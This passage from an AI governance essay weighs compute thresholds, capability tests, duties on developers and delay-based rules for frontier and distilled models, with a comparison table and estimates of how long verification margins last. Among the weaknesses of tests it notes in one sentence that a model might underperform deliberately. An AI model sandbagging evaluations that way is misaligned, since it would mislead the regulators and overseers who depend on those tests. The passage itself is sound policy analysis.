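A cap on inference speed has the same weakness. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example limit of 10²⁰ operations per second for running an AI system. A model with 100 billion active parameters could write about 500 million tokens per second under that limit. If engineers cut the operations per token by three quarters, it could write 2 billion.

### Capability tests as a second trigger

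A test of hacking skill, for example, could identify a small distilled model that has the skill, however little compute was used to train it, and clear a pruned model that has lost it. Heim and Koessler recommend using such tests after the compute filter. But if only crossing the compute threshold triggers a test, nobody has to test the distilled models below it. Tests therefore need a separate trigger, such as a lower compute threshold for models distilled from a covered model.

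This would have been manageable at the end of 2024, when Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations that had trained models above 10²⁵ operations and fewer than 40 above 10²⁴. The numbers are surely higher now, but applying the lower threshold only to distilled models would limit the extra work.

A regulator can usually test only the original model and assume that its pruned and quantized versions are no more dangerous, since compression seldom adds ability. A student model distilled from the original has new weights and needs its own test, because the original's results are only a rough guide to what the student learned.

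The tests are the weak point. Small changes in a test's wording can change a model's score, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Developers can choose favorable tests, and a model might underperform deliberately. Tests also come after training has begun, which is too late to trigger a duty to protect the training run. Heim and Koessler considered converting test results into "effective compute", the amount of training that would have produced the same performance with older methods. They advised regulators against this because researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, and outsiders would need confidential information to check the result.

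### Duties on developers

Lawmakers can also attach duties to companies instead of models. A company that spends more than a set amount on AI development would have to apply its safety procedures to every model it makes, whether trained from scratch, pruned or distilled. Nobody would need to decide whether a distilled model counts as a new one. Heim and Koessler like compute thresholds partly because compute tracks cost, so the thresholds spare small developers. A spending test would do this directly.

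Rules that apply only to companies above a spending threshold would miss a small company that distills someone else's model. This gap grows as costs fall. An ability that takes $70 million of compute today could take $3.5 million in about two years, which a company below any likely threshold could easily afford. A company-wide duty can also waste effort on harmless models unless the company can match its precautions to what each model can do.

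| Proposal | What it improves | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the teacher | Covers distilled models | Covers many trivial ones | Hard to verify, and a poor guide to ability |
| Trace descent through weights | Covers models built on other companies' weights | Record-keeping at every step | Misses students with new weights |
| Revise the number | Keeps pace with efficiency | Uncertainty for developers | No agreed rate or direction |
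| Use a percentile | Adjusts automatically | Yearly data on all models | Distorted by copies, and unknown before training |
| Add inference compute | Covers long reasoning | Monitoring of users | Falls when engineers prune the model |
| Test capabilities | Measures ability directly | Expensive expert work | Unreliable, and late |
| Put duties on developers | Covers all of a company's models | Some effort on harmless models | Misses small companies |

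The best combination is duties on developers and capability tests. The duties would cover the companies most likely to produce new dangers, including all their compressed and distilled models, while the tests would catch strong student models from smaller companies that fall below the spending limit. Neither policy depends on knowing the exact rate of progress, although the spending limit and the lower threshold for tests would still need occasional revision.

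### What can a rule that buys time achieve?

Some rules aim only to delay the spread of an ability while defenders prepare. In August 2025, the best open models that fit on one gaming graphics card trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. A law that makes leading developers restrict access to a dangerous ability, but does nothing about small open models, may therefore delay the ability's spread by about a year. That could be enough time to fix known software flaws, but probably not to build defenses that take longer, such as new vaccine factories.

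Quantization has already shortened that delay. The comparison assumed 4-bit weights, and at 16 bits the card would hold a little over a quarter as many parameters. If the size needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, which is a rough guide, the same card would trail by about 14 months more with 16-bit weights. Reliance on long reasoning has the opposite effect. Ord argues that open-weight models become less useful, and less dangerous, when they need vast amounts of inference compute, because most people who download them can't afford it.

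Distillation makes rules that apply before training more valuable than rules that apply after it. A student model can't copy an ability until some teacher model has it, so a rule that prevents the first teacher from being built also prevents students from being distilled from it. Once the teacher is in use, others can train models on its answers, even if its weights stay secret.

A limit on training compute would weaken over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, more groups can break an international agreement, and that finding hidden computing capacity becomes unworkable before tracking new chips or supervising known facilities does. Suppose that when an agreement begins, a dangerous model needs 100 times as much compute as inspectors might miss. That margin lasts 4.2 years if efficiency triples each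 year, and 17.6 years if it improves 1.3-fold a year. For the margin to last ten years, efficiency would have to improve by less than 1.6-fold a year, slower than the 1.9- to 2.8-fold gains in the main estimates.
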